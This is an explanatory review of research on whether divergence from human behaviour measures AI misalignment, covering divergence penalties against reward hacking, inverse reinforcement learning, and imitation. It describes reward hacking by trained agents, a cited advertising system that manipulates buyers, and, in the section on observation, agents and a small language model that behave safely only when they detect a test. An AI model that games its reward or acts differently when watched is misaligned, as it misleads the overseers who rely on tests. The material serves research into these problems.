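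They also prove that no comparable guarantee exists for penalties on action distributions, for any f-divergence and however the penalty is scaled. The proof resembles the backup example. In one state, the reference policy leaves for good with probability 1 − γ per step, and the new policy leaves twice as often. The true reward favours staying and the proxy favours leaving. At a discount of 0.99, leaving 2% of the time instead of 1% gives a divergence of only 0.004 nats, but staying's share of the combined occupancy of that state and the next falls from a half to a third. As the discount approaches 1, the divergence shrinks towards zero but the shift in occupancy does not. In the theorem, the penalty is fixed before the task is chosen, so the result does not rule out finding a weight that works for a particular task.

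### Insulin

In a less artificial case, an agent observes the blood glucose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and chooses how much insulin to give her. The true reward measures the risk to her health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the reference policy with one that is slightly more likely to give a little less insulin. The action distributions look similar, but the second policy leaves the patient's typical glucose level far outside the healthy range.

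Each small dose changes the patient's glucose level, which is part of the state in which the agent chooses the next dose. A penalty on actions compares the doses that the agent and the reference policy would give at the current level, however unhealthy it is. An occupancy penalty also reflects how rarely the reference policy would have let the patient reach that level.

### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

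Besides traffic and glucose, Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions, a language model trained on a small reward model's scores, and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. When the robot stands in the sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered to it.

In the traffic task, the reference policy was a network that imitated a standard model of human driving, and in the glucose task it imitated a control program. None of the reference policies were recordings of people. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty weight the researchers found. Higher is better.

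| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared, state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Chi-squared, state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL, state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
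| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its reference policy. Occupancy penalties had their largest advantage in the tomato grid, where the chi-squared version even beat the agent trained on the true reward. In the glucose task, neither action penalty improved on the reference policy, while a chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the action penalties brought essentially no improvement, and the best occupancy penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap.

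Action penalties did nearly as well in traffic, where they closed about 70% of the gap, compared with 84% for the best occupancy penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain this, but the type of loophole probably matters. An action penalty directly penalizes standing still on a slip road because that action is unusual at every moment, whereas giving slightly too little insulin is never unusual on any one occasion.

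The two kinds of penalty are identical for the language model, so the table has no occupancy results for it. The model gives one response to one prompt, so the discount is effectively 0 and the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for KL, the occupancy divergence also equals the discounted sum of the per-step divergences when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

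They expect the equivalence to fail when language models converse over many turns or use tools. For KL, whether it fails depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the agent's entire transcript, only one history leads to each state, and any randomness in the environment cancels, as in the chain rule. The occupancy divergence is then still the discounted sum of the per-step divergences, so computing it separately adds no information. The two differ when many transcripts can lead to the same state, such as a disk without a backup.

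The choice between chi-squared and KL matters less than the choice between occupancy and actions. With penalties on state-action occupancy, chi-squared had the higher median in all four environments, but the difference was large only in the tomato grid. For the language model, its main benefit was more consistent results across runs. A separate language model judged the trained models' responses against the reference model's, and the five chi-squared runs won 52 to 54% of comparisons. The KL runs won 12 to 54%, because one had ended in reward hacking.

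All these comparisons favour the method somewhat, since the researchers chose each penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer doesn't have. In the glucose experiments, when the weight equalled the proxy's standard deviation, the agent with a chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6. In theory, the guarantee holds for any weight at or above the recommended value, which is never more than that standard deviation. A policy that maximised the objective therefore couldn't have scored below the reference policy, so either the training or the estimate of the divergence must have failed.

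### The cost of estimating occupancy

An action divergence is easy to compute because both policies can output their action probabilities, but there is no direct way to compute how often a policy will reach a state in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a *discriminator*, a network that classifies whether a state and action came from the agent or the reference policy. A perfectly trained discriminator would output the log ratio of the two occupancy measures. In each training round, they collect runs from both policies, update the discriminator, subtract a penalty based on its output from the agent's rewards, and then update the agent.

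This takes extra computation and fresh runs from the reference policy, which are much harder to collect from a person than from a program. It can also be unstable, since χ² uses the exponential of the network's output. Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². Without a cap, training crashed. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little, but any cap limits the penalty in states where it should be infinite in theory.

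In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that agents trained with the original method still did things the reference policy never did. They blame an undertrained discriminator, which received only a few updates per round. With many more updates, the agents did such things much less often. Liu and colleagues also prove an error bound for the estimated ratio that shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound can take sixteen times as much data.

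Their own method trains the agent against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. The guaranteed gain becomes

r × gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

In the earlier example with r at 0.8, the new formula raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations when χ² is 1, and reduces the possible loss from 0.25 to 0.24 when χ² is 4. But the two formulas are positive for exactly the same policies, so the new one guarantees larger improvements without showing that any additional policy is better than the reference.

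In experiments on the same five tasks, Liu and colleagues' agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the original method, and comparable true rewards. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, because the agents were trained for the worst case. The worst-case figures also exclude runs that included behaviour the reference policy never showed. Liu and colleagues report those runs separately.

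A more basic objection is that the penalty may block good policies along with bad ones. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four grid worlds. They checked whether any penalty weight would make a policy trained on the true reward score higher than both a safe reference policy and a policy that exploited the flawed reward. They tried KL and the square root of chi-squared, each with two ways of adding randomness to the policies. In nine of the sixteen combinations, no weight worked in any of ten repetitions, because a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit also made the policy trained on the true reward score below the reference policy.

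The test scores only three fixed policies, so it can't rule out that training with the penalty would find an intermediate policy. The outcome also depends on the reference policy. In the tomato grid, a suitable weight existed in at most 30% of Opryshko and colleagues' repetitions, whereas occupancy penalties worked well for Laidlaw and colleagues in their version. Laidlaw and colleagues used a reference policy that had already learned the true task but took a random action a tenth of the time, so the best policy was probably close to it.

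Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no reference policy. Before learning from a surprising reward, their agent predicts how its behaviour would change, and it rejects the experience if the new behaviour would be worse by its current estimate of value. In seven tasks, the agent performed as well as agents trained on the true reward. However, it needs initial data free of reward hacking, and it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train in the three robot-control tasks.

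## What human behaviour reveals about intent

The researchers who tested divergence penalties on traffic and insulin tasks had written the true reward themselves. With a real person, we have to infer her aims from what she does before we can treat a divergence from her behaviour as a conflict with those aims. That requires a theory of how people's wants affect their choices.

### Noisy rationality

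The usual theory allows for mistakes. *Noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, is the assumption that a person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the average return she would get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and the sum runs over every available action b. The rationality parameter β sets how consistently she picks the better action. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. (Explicable Policy Search relies on the same assumption, but about what an observer expects of an agent.)

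In a choice between two options, the log odds of choosing one over the other are β times the difference in their values. If a colleague can only ask or archive, and asking is worth one unit more to her, she asks 62% of the time when β is 0.5 and 99.3% when β is 5.

We can infer this product from people's choices, but not its two factors. In the full-disk example, people ask 2.4 times as often as they archive, so the product is ln 2.4, or 0.88. With value measured in minutes of the colleague's time, a careless chooser with a β of 0.1 would choose in this ratio if she valued asking 8.8 minutes more than archiving, and so would a careful chooser with a β of 10 who valued it only five seconds more.

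Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a learner with the wrong β still gets the person's order of preference right, because the mistake only scales the whole reward. But the strength of a preference matters when someone weighs it against a drawback whose size is known from other evidence, such as a delay. By the same calculation, the careless chooser would accept a delay of up to about 42 minutes to ask rather than delete, and the careful chooser about 25 seconds. If asking held up the work for ten minutes, only the careful chooser would prefer to delete.

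The formula also shows how poorly a divergence can reflect aims. An assistant could value the three actions exactly as people do but have three times their β. It would then ask in 93% of cases, archive in nearly 7% and almost never delete. Its KL(AI || human) would be 0.171 nats, not far below the 0.191 of the assistant that deletes in a tenth of cases.

Suppose an assistant has people's values but only 0.38 times their β. It asks in 52% of cases, archives in 37% and deletes in 10%, close to the 50%, 40% and 10% in the AI column of our example. The divergence of the example's AI from this assistant is 0.0015 nats, so the supervisor reading the log would need about 2,000 requests to tell them apart at odds of 20 to 1. The AI column could come from a reward for gigabytes freed or from people's own values combined with careless choice.

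### From behaviour to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward behind a policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses. The first is to teach a robot an expert's skill, and here the inferred reward need not be the expert's real one as long as the robot learns the task. The second is to find out what a person wants, which does require the real reward. A claim of misalignment depends on this second use.

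Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, a rule that connects rewards to policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common: noisy rationality; optimality, in which the person always acts as well as possible; and maximal causal entropy, in which she maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions.

A person who always acts optimally reveals less about her preferences than one who sometimes doesn't. If a colleague always asks before acting on a folder, we learn that she likes asking best, but not whether she would mind deleting the folder more than archiving it. If she is noisily rational and asks 70 times, archives 29 times and deletes once, we can infer that she prefers asking to archiving and archiving to deleting. Skalse and Abate state the general result that, when the behavioural model is correct, noisy rationality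 and maximal causal entropy both let us recover the person's ranking of all policies. Optimality generally doesn't, because two rewards can have the same best policies and rank the rest differently.

The condition "when the behavioural model is correct" is hard to meet. People discount the future in ways that standard models leave out, and many avoid risk where a noisily rational person would be risk-neutral. Skalse and Abate cite work that adds such biases to the model by hand. They also cite Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn the model from data in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties.

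### Planners and rewards

A deeper obstacle to learning the model is that an observer sees only a person's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward paired with a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into a policy and includes all her skill, biases and blunders. Her behaviour is the result of applying the planner to the reward.

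If a colleague deletes a folder of holiday photographs while clearing a disk, the sensible explanation is that she wanted to keep them and misread the folder's name. But three absurd explanations fit everything she has ever done just as well.

| Planner | Reward | Why she deleted the photographs | What an AI serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted them gone | Copy her, mistakes included |
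| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to do anything but this | Whatever she would not do |
| Indifferent to rewards | 0 for everything | She wanted nothing | Anything at all |

Anyone who counts every departure by an AI from human behaviour as a fault in effect assumes that people are fully rational and that everything they do reflects what they want.

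More observation can't settle which reward a person is pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and even then, for any reward, some planner turns it into exactly that behaviour. The AI also can't choose a policy that is safe under every reward. Applying a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the AI follows, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

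The absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit her behaviour, so a scientist's usual preference for the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward generates her behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd pair adds only a line or two, such as "reward whatever the policy does", to a program for the policy.

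The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how far she strays from her own interests in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include that difference and thousands like it. It would also need many judgements about what counts as a mistake, and these vary between cultures, between individuals and even from day to day in the same person. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

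Simplicity provably can't distinguish the sensible pairing of a person's wants and planner from one in which every want and every tendency of the planner is reversed. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple, but it implies that the person hates everything she seems to love.

One objection to the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is shortest. The result covers only languages in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum have short programs, but most ordinary languages qualify. Counting running time as well as length still leaves absurd pairs among the simplest. Absurd pairs can also meet a requirement that the planner and the reward be about equally complex, by using one of the explanations in the table for some situations and another for the rest.

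### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have derived from behaviour alone. We need such assumptions even when we ask a person what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour, and to trust it we have to assume that people usually know what they want and say so.

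Noisy rationality is a normative assumption too. Fixing β at a positive value excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners, but we can still misread mistakes as preferences. In a single decision, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability, divided by β, reproduces any choice frequencies in which every action has some chance. If people often delete the wrong folder because two names look alike, we could therefore infer that they somewhat like deleting it.

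Evidence from inside the decision-maker can help distinguish motives that lead to the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two exactly opposite rewards could explain why. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

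If Alice were a program, we could check whether its decision depended on an estimate based on the cards or one based on Bob's manner. That works only if we know what the program's variables stand for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. In ordinary life we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this already relies on many assumptions about what people are like.

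Behaviour is even weaker evidence of what people want when the AI has influenced it. An advertising system could manipulate people into buying a product and then count the purchases as proof that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that when a person is not fully rational, her own choices do not maximise her reward, so an AI trying to maximise it can do better by taking her decisions away from her.

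### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters a great deal how its errors affect the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, gives a simple example. A person in a grid world can collect either a nearby reward or a distant one. She plans no more than four steps ahead, so she sees only the nearby reward and takes it. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much better. In tests on randomly generated tasks and a driving simulation, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some kinds of irrationality even made the reward easier to infer for a learner with a correct model of them.

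*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) relates error in the human model to error in the inferred reward. It measures the first by KL(human || model) and the second by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

An arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a human can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by more than half the largest possible squared distance.

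Hong and colleagues change the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data. In their illustration, actions range from 0 to 1, and a number θ determines whether she prefers the low end or the high end. A learner sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but she also favours a tiny interval around 1, the action the learner saw. The interval is so narrow that her policy barely diverges from the model's. Hong and colleagues concede that such a person is contrived, since she would be very unlikely to choose almost identical actions just outside the interval.

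Their good news applies when her choices depend on her reward in a regular way. The condition is *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising some part of the reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, a better chocolate never brings back the vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL(human || model)

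where the divergence covers the states she visits, and c measures how sharply her choice probabilities respond to the reward. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.2. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the typical error takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The guarantee weakens as c gets smaller. For a noisily rational person with β = 1 who chooses between two options, c can't exceed the product of the two choice probabilities. If she picks one option 70% of the time, that product is 0.21 and the factor 2/c is at least 9.5. At 99%, the factor is at least 202. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most predictable people, because their choices, like those of a colleague who always asks, reveal little about their intent.

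The condition can also fail in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these bounds are very loose. For example, with five actions, rewards of at most 3, and a modelled discount factor of 0.98 when the person's true one is 0.97, the formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 500 nats, a limit too high to be useful.

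Their experiments are more reassuring. In three grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or were too impatient, and in a Moon-landing game, people who misjudged the controls or were still learning. Reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. They then recorded ten real players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained a network to imitate them. The learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily as its model of them moved from near-perfect play towards this network.

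This evidence is encouraging, but it covers a narrow case. The unknown reward in each experiment was a single number, and the "human" in the last one was a network trained on ten people's play. An inference about everything someone cares about could go wrong in many more ways.

### The case for pessimism

Skalse and Abate, by contrast, prove that noisy rationality and the other two standard models offer no useful guarantee if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions.

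The proof for the discount factor uses *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. With the right discount factor, these changes cancel over a run and don't affect which policies are better. Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 for someone whose real one is 0.98. It can't distinguish her reward from a version with such a bonus of 1,000 points for a full disk, because the bonus cancels under the assumed discount factor. Under her real discount factor, the bonus leaves about 10 points for every further step on which the disk stays full. An agent trained on that version might never free any space.

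The learner need not pick such a strange reward. Restricting it to a limited class of rewards might avoid the problem, but Skalse and Abate point out that the class must still include the true reward.

A similar result has been proved for small errors in the observed policy. Suppose a person with β = 1 can only ask or archive, and values asking 0.01 more. She asks 50.25% of the time. If her preference were reversed, she would ask 49.75% of the time. The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.00005 nats, and a thousand recorded choices would not be enough to distinguish them reliably.

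Skalse and Abate's measure of reward error counts this reversal as the largest possible error, because it ignores the strength of the preference. That seems too severe if the person hardly cares which option she gets. But her choices alone can't show whether she has a weak preference or has a strong one and chooses carelessly.

Hong and colleagues disagree with Skalse and Abate less than it seems. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out the shaped rewards behind the result about discount factors. They also average over data sets, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every reward. Skalse and Abate object that a single best reward rarely exists in practice. They also object to measuring reward error by squared distance, because doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any preference, while a tiny reward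 and its opposite are close together despite implying opposite preferences.

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Someone who never archives may not know that the archive exists. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which such mistakes sometimes led to catastrophically bad inferences.

Language models may add a further bias when developers use them to interpret human behaviour. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) report such a bias in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. A model that overestimates people's rationality will tend to take their mistakes as evidence of what they want.

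### Means mistaken for ends

Even a rational person's choices can mislead an observer about what she values, because she often chooses things for their consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes their taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes it but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

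The paper uses an environment with three states to show how much harm a slight confusion of the two can do. In the everyday state, which earns nothing, each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability, say one in a hundred. Success leads to a chore that loses the agent 1 point per step. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which earns, say, 100 points, after which it returns to the everyday state. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 points per step, while one that stays at the chore forever earns −1, the worst possible result.

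The chore is unpleasant but valuable because the goal is one step away. Its value, measured by future reward, is about 97 points higher than that of the everyday state, and the goal's is about 99 points higher. Suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% this value. An agent that stays at the chore then gets about 1.9 points of learned reward per step, while one that keeps moving averages only 1.0. An agent maximising the learned reward therefore stays at the chore.

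Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, once the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

They also prove that a standard way of learning rewards can cause the confusion. The learner sees which of two short stretches of behaviour a person prefers, and assumes that her choice is noisily rational and based only on the rewards within them. If she also considers where each stretch leads, and both stretches are single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. The confusion is then complete, and with a success rate of one in a hundred, any goal worth more than about 1.01 points keeps the agent at the chore.

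The theorems about the agent's behaviour cover only this three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be less tidy mixtures. They give a real example that looks similar. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung.

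Comparing the agent's actions directly with human behaviour would easily reveal this failure, because a person doing the chore moves on and the agent never does. Although the divergence contains no information about what the person wants, it is a better warning here than the inferred reward.

### What each reading assumes

Only interpreting a divergence as misalignment requires a link between what people do and what they want. Surprise requires a model of the observer's beliefs about the AI. Mechergui and Sreedharan separate her beliefs about what the AI can do from her beliefs about how it plans, since she may underestimate a robot's reasoning ability.

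| Reading | What we compare the AI with | What we must assume about people | A typical way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | What people do | Nothing about their aims, only that the records represent the right people and situations | The records miss rare actions |
| Surprise | What an observer expects the AI to do | A model of her beliefs about the AI's abilities, its planning and its environment | We use what she would do herself in place of what she expects |
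| Misalignment | What a person wants | A planner that links her behaviour to her wants, such as noisy rationality, or a reason to trust the people chosen for comparison | We read a mistake as a wish, or a means as an end |

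## When a difference in behaviour is misalignment

An AI can act differently from a person without acting against her, so anyone who reads a divergence as misalignment needs an argument that connects the two. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The human acts well in these situations.
2. She would want the AI to act as she does.
3. Every departure from her behaviour counts against the AI, and it counts for more the less likely she would have been to do the same.
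4. The situations in which we observe the AI include the ones that matter.

If all four were true, KL(AI || human) would be a reasonable measure of misalignment. Each is true often enough to seem plausible but also fails in ordinary cases.

### When the human is wrong

Suppose the managers of a firm reject 60% of well-qualified applicants over fifty, only because of their age. An AI that ignores age accepts all the well-qualified applicants. On the applications from those over fifty, KL(AI || managers) is ln(1/0.40), or 0.92 nats. This is nearly five times the divergence in the full-disk example, and all of it comes from the managers' prejudice.

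The divergence is much smaller when an AI avoids a rare human mistake than when it avoids a common one. If a pharmacist misreads a decimal point once in two hundred prescriptions, an AI that never does so but otherwise acts like her diverges from her by only 0.005 nats. In general, if an AI never does something that people do with probability p, and keeps their other actions in the same proportions, the divergence is ln(1/(1 − p)).

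Pooling the decisions of many careful people would make each particular mistake rare, because they make mistakes in different places. But it wouldn't remove a bias that most of them share. Somebody has to decide whether the managers' choices show a prejudice or a legitimate preference, and they can't tell from the record of those choices alone.

### When the AI knows or can do more

Suppose doctors prescribe penicillin to 97% of patients with a certain infection and another antibiotic to the rest. A doctor prescribes penicillin to one patient, but an AI finds a penicillin allergy in the patient's records from a different hospital, which the doctor hasn't seen, and prescribes the other antibiotic. The divergence for that decision is 3.5 nats. The doctor decided well given what she knew, but she wouldn't want the AI to prescribe penicillin too.

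We could instead compare the AI's actions with what she would do in its place. In *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines the user operating the AI by remote control, so that her actions take the same form as the AI's. If the AI has skills she lacks, another AI can help her. For example, it could handle a robot's basic motions while she combines them into a complex task.

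This makes the second premise hold by changing the human policy. Records of what doctors actually prescribed are no longer enough, so someone has to show doctors the fuller file and record their choices again. That is practical for an overlooked allergy but much harder for a treatment that no doctor would think of or be able to assess.

### When the AI cannot keep up

Christiano writes that the attraction of a copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". His main objection concerns machines that can't do everything people do. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as a person does.

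If the robot fails every time, its KL(robot || human) is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because people never do that. By this measure, the robot therefore matches people most closely by always failing. Even if people stacked slowly once in ten thousand trials, the robot with the lowest divergence would succeed only about once in five hundred, because it would fail and stack slowly in the same ratio as people do. Reversing the divergence doesn't help, because the robot can never stack quickly, which makes KL(human || robot) infinite whatever else it does.

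The person here wants something she never does herself. Christiano concludes that training a system to imitate people doesn't guarantee that it will do only what they would do, and that we shouldn't want such a guarantee.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests asking the person to adapt instead. A human and an AI both attempt the task, and a second AI guesses which of them produced each result. The human tries to pass for the AI but must always complete the task, while the AI only tries to pass for the human. In the block-stacking example, the human would slow down to ten seconds. The robot would then have to stack the blocks successfully too, because a collapse would identify it as the AI.

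This can teach the AI only behaviour that both it and the human can produce and that the judge can't tell apart, which may be less than either can do alone. If the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, they share no way of moving. The human also has to understand how the judge recognises her. Because she ends up demonstrating for the AI's benefit, the AI may match her perfectly and still stack blocks very differently from how people ordinarily do.

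### Improbable actions and harmful ones

The third premise is that a departure is more serious the less probable it is. Suppose two roads lead from a woman's house to the station. They take equally long and she doesn't care which she uses, but out of habit she takes the northern one 95 times in 100. A driverless car that always takes the southern road diverges from her behaviour by 3.0 nats, the same as the robot that always drops the blocks.

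A defender of the premise can answer that we have listed the actions badly. If both roads count as one action, "drive to the station", the divergence disappears. KL suits this regrouping because it splits exactly into a part between groups of actions and a part within them. In the full-disk example, we can group asking with archiving, since neither loses a file, and leave deletion on its own. Then 0.145 of the 0.191 nats come from how often the AI deletes, and 0.046 from how it chooses between asking and archiving.

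But we have to know what the user cares about before we can group the actions. The two roads belong in the same group only if she doesn't mind which one she takes. If the southern one passes a school as the children are leaving, she might mind a great deal. A sensible grouping can make the divergence a much better sign of misalignment, but only because it already reflects her preferences.

Misalignment can also produce a small divergence. If an assistant that pays bills sends a user's savings to a stranger once in a thousand requests, and people entrusted with the same job do so once in a hundred thousand, the divergence is only 0.0036 nats. But Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that even rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale.

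Using the largest ratio instead of the average would show clearly that the assistant misdirects payments a hundred times as often as people do, but signing emails "Cheers" a hundred times as often as people do would stand out just as much. To tell the two apart, we have to multiply each difference in probability by what the action costs. If a misdirected payment costs £20,000, the AI's extra mistakes cost an average of £19.80 per request, and the unusual sign-off costs nothing. The user would worry about this expected cost, which we calculate without using the divergence.

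Testers may also miss such an action altogether. They need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

### When the AI acts like a human only under observation

More requests would not help if the AI behaved differently when tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what a tester can conclude about such a system. It defines an alignment hypothesis as a complete account of how a system would act in every possible interaction. Two hypotheses are *normatively indistinguishable* under a test if they assign the same probability to everything the tester could observe. Passing the test is then no evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

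His theorem has three assumptions. The tester sees only a finite set of interactions. The system's behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with being tested, such as the wording of a prompt. Two hypotheses about the system agree on every tested interaction but differ elsewhere. If each action in the test has the same probability under both hypotheses, then so does every possible record of the test, and no rule for interpreting the record can do better than guessing which hypothesis is true.

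The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional. If the assumptions hold, the theorem shows that running more tests of the same kind can't help. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that testing is useless or that well-behaved systems are deceptive.

He illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava and a bridge. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but are there only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another follows a safe path when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

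| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. Santos-Grueiro wrote the agents' rules himself, so the figures show what is possible, not what training tends to produce. His result with a small language model has the same limit, because he trained the model to switch its response when its instructions said it was being evaluated.

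He also describes an agent that needs the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. This agent is incompetent, whereas the one that takes the shortcut has a different aim. A tester who sees only guarded bridges can't distinguish either from the agent that is always careful.

An agent's behaviour can't change between tests and use by more than its signal allows, however. Santos-Grueiro proves that

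total variation between test and use ≤ √(2 × information in the signal)

where the information, in nats, is what the signal reveals about whether the agent is in a test, if both are equally likely beforehand. The guardrails carry 0.216 nats, so the limit is 0.66, and the agent's failure rate actually rose by 0.48. Even a very faint signal leaves some room. One that carries 0.005 nats still allows a total variation of 0.1.

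The best reply is to remove the signal by having auditors pick requests at random from real use and examine them after the AI has acted, so that nothing distinguishes the audited requests from the others. This restores the fourth premise for situations that come up regularly, but not for those that have yet to arise, such as an assistant's first chance to move large sums of money. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding evidence from the model's internal states, although he doesn't claim that current tools for reading them can provide strong guarantees.

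### Human-likeness as a safety margin

People can be biased, ignorant and slow, but there are some things they practically never do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue from this that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

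On this view, human-likeness provides a safety margin but doesn't define alignment. The imitator may reproduce the managers' prejudice and the pharmacist's slips, as long as it stays within a range of behaviour that excludes the very worst outcomes. An example like the two roads therefore doesn't count against this view.

A better objection is that imitation may fail in situations the training data don't cover. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, points out that a system trained to predict human decisions should learn something like the planning behind them. It might learn to plan well without learning the aims or limits of human planning. Records of human behaviour are evidence against that possibility, since people don't act like ruthless planners with inhuman goals. But the records only provide this evidence if they include situations where such a planner would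 have acted differently from a person, and those situations may be missing from the data.

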